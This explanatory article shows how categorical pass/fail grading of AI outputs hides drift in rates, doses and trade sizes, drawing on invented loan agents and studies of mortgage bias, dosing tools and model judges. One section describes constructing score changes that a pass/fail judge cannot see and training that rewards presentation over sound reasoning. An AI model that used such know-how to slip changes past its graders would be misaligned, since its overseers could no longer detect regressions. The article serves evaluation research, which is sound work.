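# How categorical grading of AI decisions hides drift in prices, doses and other amounts

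## Verdicts, amounts and the running example

Many AI systems produce numbers that someone then acts on, such as a mortgage rate, a daily drug dose or the size of a trade. Evaluators often sort these outputs into categories ("within policy", "unsafe") and report the share in each. This categorical grading is easy to do and easy to read, and it is the right measure for some decisions, but it discards the number. Two versions of a system can have nearly the same pass rate even when one produces noticeably higher rates, doses or trade sizes than the other, because the pass rate changes only when an output moves from one category to another.

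An *amount* is a numerical output that forms or accompanies a system's decision. A *verdict* is a category assigned to the decision, such as approve or deny, pass or fail. A *cutoff* is the value at which an amount changes from one category to the next, and *dichotomization* means using a cutoff to turn a continuous measurement into two categories. *Drift* is a systematic change in a system's outputs on comparable cases, whether between versions, over time or between conditions.

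### A loan-pricing agent

Suppose a lender runs an AI agent that quotes interest rates. On a set of test applications, its quotes average 10.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The grader is a program that passes any quote up to 12%. An update to the agent raises the average to 10.4% without changing the spread, which adds about $800 to the first year's interest on a $200,000 loan. An evaluator who receives only the pass rate sees it fall slightly, from 99.4% to 97.7%.

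The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. It is most informative when the values follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve in which about 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. The loan example assumes such a curve. Before the update, about 95% of quotes lay between 8.4% and 11.6%. The cutoff was 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and about 6 quotes in 1,000 exceeded it. After the update, the cutoff was 2 standard deviations above the average, and about 23 quotes in 1,000 exceeded it. Most of the curve moved within the range below the cutoff, where the grader treats all quotes alike.

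An evaluator sees only a sample from the curve. Suppose she draws 100 quotes from the updated agent and they average 10.4%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here it runs from about 10.24% to 10.56%, so the old average of 10.0% is well outside it. If she reduces the same 100 quotes to pass or fail verdicts, about two fail. The old version would produce two or more failures by chance in roughly one of every eight batches of 100, so two failures are weak evidence that anything has changed.

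This is a difference in statistical power, which *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* (Morera, Dane'el and colleagues, 2023) defines as the chance that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. With 100 quotes from each version, a standard comparison of the two averages would detect the loan agent's shift about 94% of the time. A comparison of the two pass rates would need many times as many quotes to detect it as often.

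### The terms in lending, dosing and trading

A real study of mortgage lending includes both a verdict and an amount. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave commercial large language models (LLMs) real mortgage applications in which they had varied the applicant's race and credit score. They asked the models for a verdict on whether to approve the loan (1 or 0) and for an amount, the interest rate to offer, chosen from a menu of 3.0% to 10.0% in half-point steps. Bowen, Price and colleagues reproduce the prompt in their slides *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks*. Here the model issues the verdict itself, whereas the invented lender's grader produces one by comparing the rate with 12%. Either way, a table of verdicts leaves out the rate. The models recommended more denials and higher rates for Black applicants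 than for otherwise identical white applicants, which is drift between conditions rather than between versions.

*Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* (Bizer, Garcia Valencia and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool built on GPT-4 that adjusts doses of tacrolimus, a drug that helps prevent rejection of a transplanted kidney. Each simulated case gave the tool a blood level, the current daily dose and a target range for the blood level. The tool replied with an amount, the new daily dose in milligrams. The verdict was "protocol-adherent" if the tool changed the dose in the right direction, calculated the change correctly, and ended inside the protocol's dose range or within 0.1 mg of it. The verdict therefore depends on two cutoffs, one at each end of the dose range. In ten cases the dose range was 3.6 to 3.9 mg. The drug comes in half-milligram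 steps, so no available dose fits between those values, but the reviewers still recorded rounding errors. Bizer and colleagues also sorted the deviations by severity, up to "sentinel" errors that could harm a patient, which preserves some of the information that a pass-or-fail verdict loses.

Trading limits are a simple example of cutoffs. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a study of AI agents that bet on prediction markets, describes a risk module that checks every order against five hard constraints. These include a cap on the money in a single trade, a cap on total open exposure, and a halt on new positions once the account has fallen by more than a set fraction from its peak. An order just under the single-trade cap and an order a tenth of that size both go through.

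Agents' choices below such limits can matter a good deal. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,400 closed positions of agents that traded cryptocurrency futures, mostly with simulated money at live prices. The relevant amount is leverage, the ratio of a position's size to the money staked on it. Users set a risk slider with five levels, and each level added about 0.425 to the leverage an agent chose. The users asked for that increase, so it isn't drift, but the same increase on the same cases after a model update would be. A cap set far above the median leverage of 5.0 would hardly detect it.

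Two runs can differ even without drift, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and so can give different answers to the same case. The *noise floor* is how much outputs differ when an unchanged system runs again on the same cases. An evaluator could measure it for the loan agent by sending the old version the same applications several times. Bizer and colleagues repeated some dosing scenarios and got identical outputs in 163 of 211 repeated cases under their first prompt, and in 183 under a revised one. Those figures show how often the answer changed but not by how many milligrams, which someone watching for drift in doses would need to know. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading scenarios through several leading models and found that the stability of the models' choices differed sharply between model families, so a noise floor measured on one model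 may not apply to another.

The verdict and the amount each have their own noise floor. For eight baseline settings, each run three times, *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports the standard deviation of the pass rate, in percentage points, and the variation in cost, as a percentage of the average cost.

Floors for pass rates can be surprisingly high. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that the pass rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how models count what they see in images, has a lower floor. Three repeats of every combination of model and condition gave a pooled standard deviation of 0.70 points. Two single runs must therefore differ by about 1.96 × 0.70 × √2, or 1.9 points, before the difference counts as real (the √2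 is there because both runs vary). The loan agent's pass rate fell by 1.7 points, which is less than either figure. The comparison is loose, since a pass rate near 99% has less room to vary than one near 50%. Still, an evaluator who has learned on other tests to ignore a two-point difference will probably ignore this one too.

### Two practices called "binary grading"

In the loan example, the grader compares a number that the system produced with a cutoff. Often there is no such number, so a person or another model gives the output a *judge score*, say from 0 to 10 or as "fully", "partially" or "not" correct, and the evaluator then reduces that score to pass or fail. People call both practices binary grading, and they share some arithmetic, but the information lost is the system's own number in the first case and a rating of its output in the second.

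An interest rate has units, and the borrower pays it whether or not anyone grades it. An evaluator who logs the rate can apply a different cutoff later. A judge score, by contrast, is an opinion produced only for the evaluation. One judge's 7 may not be equivalent to another's, and a change in the average score may come from the judge rather than the system under test.

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats each pass/fail verdict as a hidden score compared with one cutoff. Stretching all the scores away from the cutoff, or squeezing them toward it, moves none of them across, so every verdict stays the same. Adding a third grade adds a second cutoff, and the same stretch moves some answers' scores across it. Cole constructed 14 such stretches for a model judge, one for each of seven criteria on each of two sets of mathematics and science problems. All 14 were invisible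 in the pass/fail verdicts but visible with three grades.

He built these stretches by hand, though, and did not find an exactly invisible change arising in ordinary training. Finer grading also has a limit that matters more for judge scores than for amounts. If a change raises the score on every criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion reflects overall quality, as a flattering style might, even a continuous score can't distinguish it from a real improvement. Unlike the loan agent's rate, which is enough to show what the borrower pays, a judge's full score doesn't establish whether the judge was right.

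Reducing a judge's scores to pass or fail also requires deciding how to count the middle ones. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests models as judges of other models' tool calls and lets them answer 0, 0.5 or 1. It repeats the comparison with every 0.5 changed to 0 or 1, whichever agreed with a programmatic check. The new ranking of the judges was essentially uncorrelated with the old one (a rank correlation of 0.03). GPT-5.4, which had answered 0.5 in 28.2% of cases, gained 11.9 points of apparent accuracy. Much of this comes from the rule, which counts every 0.5 as correct; counting them all as wrong would have penalized the same judges. The ranking therefore depends on a decision that a pass/fail table would not show.

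### Cutting outcomes and cutting predictors

Most warnings about dichotomization in the statistical literature concern predictors, but a verdict-only evaluation dichotomizes the outcome. Suppose an analyst asks how credit scores affect the rates that the loan agent quotes. The credit score is the predictor and the rate is the outcome. Sorting applicants into "high" and "low" scores would dichotomize the predictor. A verdict-only evaluation instead replaces each rate with pass or fail.

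The best-known paper from psychology, *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, by MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, concerns predictors. In one of its examples, two measures have a correlation of 0.30 across 50 simulated cases, which is statistically significant (p = 0.03). Splitting the predictor at its median lowers the correlation to 0.21, which is not significant (p = 0.15). Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, showed that cutting one of two normally distributed variables at its mean multiplies their correlation by 0.798. Because correlation is symmetric, the loss is the same whether the analyst cuts the predictor or the outcome.

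Other hazards of splitting apply less directly to pass rates. MacCallum and colleagues also split two correlated predictors at once, and one showed a significant effect even though its coefficient was zero in the unsplit analysis. This false effect arises because the other predictor, once split, no longer accounts for everything it should, which is not an argument against pass rates as such.

Work on drug trials is a closer guide for outcomes. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, criticise counting patients as "responders" once they reach a threshold. If the threshold is a weight loss of 5%, a patient who loses 5.1% is grouped with one who loses 20% rather than one who loses 4.9%. They allow an exception where the threshold itself triggers something, such as surgery or admission to hospital.

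Safety testing in clinical trials is an even closer parallel. In *Improving analysis practice of continuous adverse event outcomes in randomised controlled trials*, Chis Ster, Phillips and colleagues (2021) looked at blood tests whose results trials routinely classify as normal or abnormal. Across three trials and ten blood tests, a standard test on the counts of abnormal results flagged one possible side effect, while estimating the same proportions from the averages and spread of the raw values flagged three. The second method depends on assumptions about the shape of the distribution, and Chis Ster and colleagues treat all of these as signals to follow up, not as established harms.

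The warnings came from several fields, largely for reasons specific to each. In psychology, Cohen traced the habit to test builders of the pre-computer era, who divided scores into high and low to save calculation and usually corrected for the loss afterwards. He estimated that a split at the mean is equivalent to discarding about 38% of the cases. In medical statistics, *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) likened a split at the median to discarding a third of the data. In education, the concern arose from the No Child Left Behind Act, under which American states judged schools by the percentage of pupils above a "proficient" score. *The problem with "proficiency"* (Ho, 2008) argued that this percentage gives a limited and unrepresentative picture of how scores are changing. Industrial inspectors who test a sample from each batch of goods can either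 count defective items or measure each item in the sample. The handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, traces this kind of sampling to Harold Dodge and gives the example of bullets, where testing every one would leave none to ship. According to ASQ's *Attribute & Variable Sampling Plans and Inspection Procedures*, measuring gives the same protection as counting with a much smaller sample, but it is more complex to administer and takes more skill.

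## When a cutoff hides a shift and when it exaggerates one

How much the pass rate changes when quotes rise depends on how many quotes are close to the cutoff. When the loan agent's average quote rose by 0.4 percentage points, its pass rate fell by only 1.7 points. Under the same cap, a second agent's quotes could rise by the same amount with no additional failures. A third agent's failure rate could go from half its quotes to most of them after a rise of just 0.1 percentage points.

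### The density at the cutoff

Suppose an update adds the same amount, δ, to every quote. Only passing quotes within δ of the cutoff change to failing, so the failing share rises by the share of old quotes in that range. For the loan agent, the range is 11.6% to 12.0%. About 1.65% of the old quotes fall in it, which accounts for the whole rise in the failing share from 0.6% to 2.3%.

If δ is small, quotes lie almost evenly across the strip, and its share is close to its width times the density there. Density means the share of outputs per unit of the amount. With f(c) for the density at the cutoff c:

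change in failing share ≈ δ × f(c)

For a normal distribution, f(c) = φ(z)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation, z is the distance from the average to the cutoff in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. That height is 0.399 at the centre, 0.054 at two standard deviations and 0.018 at two and a half.

The approximation is poor for the loan agent because half a standard deviation is not a small shift. Before the update, the density at 12% was about 0.022 per percentage point, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.9 points, roughly half the true figure. The formula uses only the density at 12%, but the density at 11.6% is three times as high. Using the density in the middle of the strip gives 1.6 points, which is close to the true figure. In general, the density at the cutoff underestimates the effect when the cutoff is in the tail and the outputs are moving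 towards it.

Lowering the cutoff by δ has the same effect on the pass rate as raising every quote by δ, so a fall in the pass rate may come from a change in the grader rather than in the system. In a small exploratory test in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), the same model output scored 23.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one filter for extracting final answers and 56.6% with another.

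### Three versions of the loan agent

| Agent before the update | Rise in every quote (percentage points) | Extra first-year interest on $200,000 | Failing before | Failing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average 10.0%, standard deviation 0.8 | 0.4 | $800 | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| No quote above 11% | 0.4 | $800 | 0% | 0% |
| Average 12.0%, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.1 | $200 | 50% | 84% |

The agent that never quotes above 11% has no quotes near the cutoff. Its quotes could all rise by a full percentage point, or $2,000 in the first year, and still pass. A larger sample wouldn't reveal the rise, because no verdict would change.

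The agent that quotes at the cap, as one trained against the cutoff might, is at the other extreme. Its density at the cutoff is about 4 per percentage point, so the formula predicts that raising its quotes by 0.1 percentage points will increase the failing share by 40 points. The true increase is 34. Per unit of extra interest, its pass rate moves about 80 times as far as the first agent's. The change in behaviour is real, since 0.1 percentage points is a full standard deviation for this agent, but the 34-point increase greatly exaggerates what borrowers lost. A second rise of 0.1 adds 14 points to the failing share and a third adds only 2, because by then nearly every quote fails.

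Snapinn and Jiang calculated the same effect for drug trials, using two groups whose averages differ by half a standard deviation. With the threshold midway between the averages, 40.1% of one group and 59.9% of the other exceed it, a gap of 20 percentage points. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation shrinks the gap to 12 points (10.6% against 22.7%), and raising it by two shrinks the gap to 3 points (1.2% against 4.0%).

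Ratios give the opposite impression. The second group's rate is 1.5 times the first's at the midway threshold and more than three times at the farthest. The loan agent's failures nearly quadrupled, which sounds much more alarming than the drop of under two points in its pass rate. A borrower couldn't learn from either figure that the average quote rose by 0.4 points.

Snapinn and Jiang suggest plotting a curve for each group that shows the share of cases below every possible value. The horizontal gap between the two curves is the shift in the amount, and the vertical gap at any value is the difference in pass rates for a cutoff placed there. If the groups differ only by a constant shift, the horizontal gap is the same everywhere, but the vertical gap still depends on the cutoff.

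Many amounts come in steps, like Bowen and colleagues' half-point mortgage rates or half-milligram tacrolimus doses, so they have no smooth density and all the cases at one step cross the cutoff together. If 30% of an agent's quotes are exactly 12.0%, the highest rate that passes, and it moves them up by one step, all of them fail at once. *Variability in Percentage Above Cut Scores Due to Discreteness in Score Scale*, a report from the testing organisation ETS, similarly finds that coarse score scales in school testing can considerably disturb the percentage of pupils above a cut score, especially if the test is short and many pupils score near the cut.

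The share beyond a cutoff can still be a useful guide to the average. *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990) re-examined health data on adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. It compared each population's average on measures such as blood pressure and alcohol consumption with the share of people beyond a clinical threshold, and found that the average predicts the share. We would expect this when whole distributions shift up or down without changing shape much, and enough people are beyond the threshold to count.

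A shift in level had a very large effect on verdicts in one audit of model judges, though the shift was in scores rather than amounts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited language models that mark essays, including essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. With a pass mark of 600 points, the most severe of the cheaper judges failed 56% of all essays even though the reference scores passed them. Correcting the judge's marks by an offset estimated from 100 essays with known scores cut that share to 10%. Most of the 56% therefore seems to come from a difference in level rather than disagreement about which essays were better. The corrected judge still misclassified about one in four essays, because it also passed 16% of all essays when they should have failed.

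### Changes that leave the pass rate where it was

Movement within a category is the simplest of these. The agent that stays below 11% shows it among passing quotes, but it can also happen among failures. Quotes of 12.2% and 25% both fail, so the failures can become much worse while their number stays the same. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far one can shrink a small decision-making model before its decisions change, guards against this by recording both the model's decisions and the average change in the probabilities it assigns to its options. The second measure can reveal a change too small to alter any decision.

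Amounts can also spread out from the cutoff or bunch up towards it. Suppose an update moves each of the original loan agent's quotes halfway to the 12% cap. A quote of 8% becomes 10%, one of 11% becomes 11.5%, and a failing quote of 12.4% becomes 12.2%. No quote crosses the cap, so the pass rate stays at 99.4%, but the average rises from 10.0% to 11.0%, two and a half times the rise in the original example.

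Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. If an update makes the agent that quotes at the cap add 0.1 points for half the applicants and subtract 0.1 for the other half, the failing share rises from 50% to 84% in the first half and falls to 16% in the second, so it stays at 50% overall. The average quote doesn't change either. This may be the change that matters most if the two halves are different kinds of borrower.

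This kind of cancellation is common in tests of compressed language models, which store their parameters less precisely to reduce running costs. Developers usually defend a compressed model by showing that its accuracy has hardly changed. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that such models often change many answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, while their accuracy stays about the same. They called these changes flips.

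Singh measured how common this is in published results for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model and its original on one task. The median share of items that changed between right and wrong was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 pairings the two accuracies were identical, yet in half of those at least 7.2% of the items had changed. In the most extreme of these, 17.17% of the items went from right to wrong and the same share went from wrong to right. Singh uses that case to illustrate the mechanism, not to show a typical size, because it has only 198 items and comes from an older, noisier group of models.

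The corrected essay judge is another example. It wrongly failed 10% of essays and wrongly passed 16%, so 26% of its verdicts were wrong, but its pass rate was only 6 points too high.

An evaluator who keeps the verdict on each case can count how many verdicts flip, allowing for flips caused by noise, and so detect flips in opposite directions that cancel out in the totals. Counting flips can't detect amounts that move within a category or draw closer to the cutoff from both sides, because no verdict changes.

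### Changes that an average misses

Tracking the average instead of the pass rate would catch the squeeze, but it would miss a change in spread alone. Suppose the original loan agent's average stays at 10.0% while its standard deviation grows from 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points, so some borrowers pay more and others less. The cutoff is now two standard deviations from the average instead of two and a half, and the failing share rises from 0.6% to 2.3%.

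For a normal distribution, a small increase in the standard deviation changes the failing share z times as much as an equal increase in the average, where z is the number of standard deviations between the average and the cutoff. Spread therefore has a larger effect than level when the cutoff is more than one standard deviation from the average. This is why an extra 0.2 points of spread changes the failing share here as much as an extra 0.4 points on every quote.

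Snapinn and Jiang discuss a drug trial in which the treated and untreated groups have the same average, but the treated group varies more and more of its patients pass the threshold for a response. Comparing averages shows no effect, while comparing response rates shows a benefit. Both results are misleading, because the drug most likely helps some patients and harms others.

Similarly, New York State's average English test score was 661 in both 2007 and 2008, while the share of pupils rated proficient rose from 68% to 71%. The education blogger Eduwonkette (2008) presented this in *Scale Score Magic!* as a reason to distrust passing rates, but the average alone would also have hidden a change. Unless rounding hid a small rise in the average, scores must have fallen elsewhere in the distribution, though neither figure shows where.

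### Cole's theorem on stretches

Two of the loan updates now look the same in the verdicts, because raising the average to 10.4% and widening the standard deviation to 1.0 each put 2.3% of quotes above the cap. Cole proves a general version of this for a judge that grades each output on several criteria. Even the pattern of agreement between those criteria doesn't reveal the change.

In Cole's model, each output i has an overall quality θᵢ, and the judge's hidden score for it on criterion j is

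Sᵢⱼ = λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

The loading λⱼ measures how strongly criterion j reflects overall quality, and εᵢⱼ is random variation specific to that criterion. Both θ and ε follow normal distributions. The output passes on criterion j if Sᵢⱼ is above a fixed cutoff τⱼ. The evaluator receives every verdict but no scores, and so can count how often each combination of passes and fails occurs. With seven criteria there are 128 combinations.

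By the theorem, two normal distributions of scores with the same cutoffs produce each combination of verdicts as often as each other if and only if one is a stretch of the other. A stretch multiplies each score's distance from the cutoff τⱼ on criterion j by a positive factor dⱼ, which may differ between criteria. It changes the average from μⱼ to τⱼ + dⱼ(μⱼ − τⱼ) and the standard deviation from σⱼ to dⱼσⱼ, but doesn't change the correlations between criteria.

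The proof starts from the pass rate on one criterion, which determines only the number of standard deviations between the average and the cutoff, (τⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ. How often two criteria agree then determines the correlation between their scores. A correlation has no units, so stretching either score doesn't change it. Averages, standard deviations and correlations completely describe a set of normal scores, so the verdicts leave only the size of each standard deviation, which is the stretch, undetermined.

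Adding a third grade, and so a second cutoff, shows whether the average rose or the spread widened. Suppose the lender's grader also marks quotes above 11% as "high". After the rise in the average, 22.7% of quotes are above 11%, compared with 15.9% after the widening. An evaluator can also calculate the average and standard deviation from the grades. If 22.7% of quotes are above 11% and 2.3% are above 12%, the two cutoffs are 0.75 and 2 standard deviations above the average. One percentage point is therefore 1.25 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.8 percentage points and the average is 10.4%.

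This calculation depends heavily on the normal curve. Without that assumption, the grades still hide any change that keeps each output within its grade. The agent could raise all its quotes below 11% to 10.9%, and none of the three grades would change. Cole says that extra grades leave less room for such changes but do not eliminate it.

### The experiments and their limits

To test the theorem on real outputs, Cole trained a small language model on his two problem sets, MATH and SciBench. A larger model graded every answer 1, 0.5 or 0 on each of the seven criteria. Cole estimated the cutoffs, loadings and variances from 8,192 early answers on each set. He then stretched the scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5 around the pass cutoff.

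The theorem guarantees that none of the 14 stretches shows up in the grades once 0.5 counts as a fail, so that result only checks the arithmetic. For three grades, Cole measured the difference between the old and new grades by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It ranged from 0.023 to 0.115. Those differences are small, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time from 1,024 answers, the number produced in one training step. The test was given both exact distributions, however. A working monitor would have to estimate them and would do worse.

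Whether ordinary training produces such stretches is a separate question. Cole also ran ten training runs that rewarded good presentation and penalised sound reasoning. All ten moved away from the pattern that his model treats as ordinary improvement, so the changes were visible in the grades. He also searched four times through pools of generated answers and found no natural example of an exactly invisible harmful change. One reweighting of the answers raised the judge's reward by 3.1 points while accuracy fell by 4.4 points, less than the five-point loss he had required. Another selection, which favoured presentation alone, raised accuracy by 5.7 points. He doesn't take these failures as proof that training could never find such a change.

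The model of ordinary improvement assumes that training changes the level or spread of overall quality, and that each criterion changes in proportion to its loading. On MATH and SciBench, the model predicted grades much better than assuming no change, but its errors were still well above sampling noise. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, it did worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that varied clinical tasks may improve one criterion at a time. The result about stretches still holds, because it assumes normally distributed scores but not a single overall quality.

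It also needs fixed cutoffs. A written cap of 12% is fixed, but the judge's cutoffs moved by several times more than sampling noise on both MATH and SciBench.

One kind of change looks like general improvement even in continuous scores. Cole built two hypothetical models to show how large a difference it could hide. Overall quality rises in one and falls in the other, but the second model also gets a boost on every criterion in proportion to that criterion's loading, which gives both models the same distribution of scores. Their predicted accuracies differ by 18 percentage points, yet each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades is as common in one as in the other. Telling the models apart takes evidence from outside the judge, such as an answer key.

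## What AI systems do when both the verdict and the amount are measured

The loan agents in the earlier examples are invented. Evidence from real systems is mixed and less conclusive than the arithmetic. The clearest example of verdicts hiding a difference in amounts is the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues. An instruction to avoid bias closed the gap in approvals between Black and white applicants but left about 40% of the gap in interest rates.

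### The mortgage experiment

Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 real loan applications from 2022 and wrote six versions of each, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). In April 2024 they sent the 6,000 prompts to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The model quoted an interest rate even when it recommended denial, so rates can be compared across all applications, not just approved ones. They also sent every prompt with the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before both the approval question and the rate question.

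| Black applicants compared with identical white applicants | Original prompt | "Use no bias" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 8.5 points lower | No detectable difference (p = 0.83) |
| Interest rate | 35.2 basis points higher | 13.8 basis points higher |

A basis point is 0.01 percentage points. On a loan of $334,000, the average in the national data, 13.8 basis points add about $460 to the first year's interest. An auditor who received only the approvals would have concluded that the instruction removed the bias.

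The instruction changed the results for white applicants too. On identical cases, their average interest rate fell by 10.7 basis points, while their approval rate stayed within sampling error of its old value. Comparing only approvals would have missed this change.

A second instruction, to comply with fair lending law, shrank both gaps by less. Adding the reported effects together implies that Black applicants' approval rate rose by 1.9 percentage points, but their average quoted interest rate also rose, by 7.5 basis points. The gap in interest rates narrowed only because white applicants' rates rose by more (17.9 basis points). An evaluator who measured only approvals would have seen an improvement for Black applicants and missed the increase in their interest rates.

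Bowen and colleagues also ran the original prompt on eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all released in 2023 or 2024 and now several generations old. All eight quoted higher rates to Black applicants, by between 6.7 and 47.3 basis points, but three showed no approval gap. The smaller Llama 3 model approved every application, so its verdicts couldn't differ between groups. The larger Llama 3 approved 99% and had a rate gap of 23.7 basis points. The third, the 2023 version of GPT-4, is more surprising because it approved 87% of each group, which left room for an approval gap. Its rate gap was 9.3 basis points.

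A weaker signal of race gave a similar result. When the prompt named a city instead of a race, GPT-4 Turbo quoted rates 6 basis points higher in the city with the largest Black share of its state's population than in the one with the smallest, but approvals did not differ significantly. With distinctively Black or white names, approvals differed by 1.3 points and rates by 10 basis points.

Approvals can still be a useful measure of bias. Under the original prompt, the approval gap was about 17 times its standard error, which made it easy to detect. It was also larger than the interest rate gap when both were measured in credit score points. The label "Black" lowered the chance of approval as much as a drop of about 120 points in a white applicant's credit score would, but it raised the interest rate only as much as a drop of about 30 points. Someone who judged the bias from approvals alone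 would have overestimated its effect on interest rates before the instruction and missed that effect afterwards.

### Exam questions and salary advice

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger contrast. The study tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B. In one experiment, each model was told that it was, for example, female, Hispanic or a refugee, and then answered 1,800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Of the 720 comparisons of accuracy between two personas in the same subject, only 5 were statistically significant, and only 2 after a correction for the number of tests.

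In another experiment, a user with one of these personas asked what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver. This time 111 of 400 comparisons were significant, compared with the roughly 20 that a 5% false-alarm rate would produce. The models tended to suggest lower salaries to women than to men, and they mostly suggested lower salaries to refugees than to other migrants.

The experiments differed in too many other ways to show that right-or-wrong grading hid a bias that dollar amounts revealed. Exam questions have correct answers, while salary advice leaves room for judgment. The model had the persona in the exam, but the user had it in the salary request. Each exam question got one answer per persona and each salary request got 30, and the statistical tests also differed.

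An experiment between these two suggests that the task matters a good deal. Sorokovikova and colleagues had a male or female user submit an answer to an exam question and asked the model whether it was correct, yes or no. Wherever the difference was significant, the model accepted the woman's answer more often, sometimes when it was wrong. So a yes-or-no verdict did reveal a consistent bias once the model was responding to a user. To isolate the effect of grading, one would split the recommended salaries at a cutoff such as $100,000 and repeat the comparisons on the same replies.

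### Asking for a verdict and deriving one

The invented lender's grader derives its verdict from the rate. In the mortgage experiment, the model gave the verdict and the rate as separate answers, and no rule connected them. The sample answers in the prompt include one approval and one denial with the same rate of 7.5%.

Nobody applied a cutoff to the mortgage rates, so a cutoff didn't hide the remaining 13.8 basis points. The experiment shows that an audit of approvals can miss a gap in price, but it can't show how much information a cutoff destroys.

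A model's yes-or-no answer may also differ from the one its own numeric rating implies. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models play survey respondents and react to 210 statements about values. When the models rated their support from 0 to 10 and the researchers split the ratings at the midpoint, 74.5% counted as support. When the same models answered yes or no, support fell to 60.7%. The drop remained when the models answered with 1 or 0 instead of words, and it remained on average when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two digits.

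The wording of the options can matter even more than the scale. In a second task, the models judged whether news headlines were positive. The share judged positive was 39.9% when ratings were split at the midpoint, 24.6% when the models chose between two neutral letters, and 59.3% when they were asked whether the headline was negative, so that "no" meant positive. Only the question had changed, but an evaluator who saw a pass rate move that much after an update would suspect the system.

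The option someone chooses can also differ from the one they price highest. Suppose one gamble offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 15% chance of $60, so that each is worth $9 on average. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often choose the gamble with the likelier prize but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. Language models sometimes do the same. An agent could therefore prefer one loan when asked to choose and value another more highly when asked for a price, and neither answer would be a rounding error.

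However, some apparent disagreement is noise. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines what one can infer by comparing the share of people who choose a sure sum over a lottery with the share who value the lottery below that sum. Random error tends to pull these shares towards 50%. If choices are noisier than valuations, the two shares can differ even when the underlying preference is the same. Evaluators of an AI system therefore need to measure how noisy each answer is before treating a mismatch as a contradiction.

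Repetition doesn't remove every mismatch, even between two amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a user's preferences to six models and asked them about flights, apartments and hotels on the user's behalf. Suppose a model says the user would pay at most $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost $200. The second flight should then need a $50 discount to be equally attractive. When Ford and colleagues asked for that discount directly, the answers often differed from the implied amount, and the differences were too persistent to be chance. A drift measured with one kind of price question may therefore not appear with another.

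A forced choice also hides how strongly a model prefers an option, or whether it prefers one at all. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared how 24 models ranked values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in concrete scenarios. Letting the models answer neutrally about abstract values screened out weak preferences and brought the two rankings much closer. When the scenarios allowed neutral answers, many models gave them so consistently that little was left to compare, and the correlation between the rankings fell to around zero or below.

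### Verdicts calculated from the amounts

Where researchers calculate the verdict from a recorded amount, the comparison is cleaner. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, asked nine models for salary estimates, raises, counter-offers and freelance prices in India. Their 39,150 prompts changed one detail at a time, such as the user's caste, religion or gender. For two otherwise identical prompts with answers a and b, they calculated the difference as a share of the average:

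gap = |a − b| ÷ ((a + b)/2) × 100%

The average gap was 20.2%. Nair and colleagues also report a verdict based on the same gaps, the share of pairs that differ by more than 10%.

The average gap and the share of pairs above the cutoff can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model's paired answers always differ by 9%, which is below the cutoff. Another model gives identical answers in nine pairs out of ten and answers 40% apart in the tenth. Its average gap is only 4%, but 10% of its pairs exceed the cutoff.

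The formula ignores which answer was higher, so random variation can also inflate the 20.2% instead of cancelling out. Nair and colleagues used the models' least random setting and separately tested whether the same groups kept getting the higher or lower figures. The second test matters because a model that gave everyone erratic salaries could have a large average gap without favouring any group.

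In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) graded the antibiotic doses that AI tools recommended and also measured how much the doses varied. Between July and September 2025, they asked the free versions of six tools for doses for three hypothetical patients with kidney injury. Six clinicians and researchers entered each case. A recommendation agreed fully with the literature if the dose, interval and infusion time all matched, and partially if only the total daily dose matched. A different daily dose counted as disagreement. Each investigator also entered every case into one tool three times and recorded how far the highest daily dose exceeded the lowest.

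| Tool | Agreement with the literature | Average variation in daily dose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 50% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 108% |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 126% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 263% |
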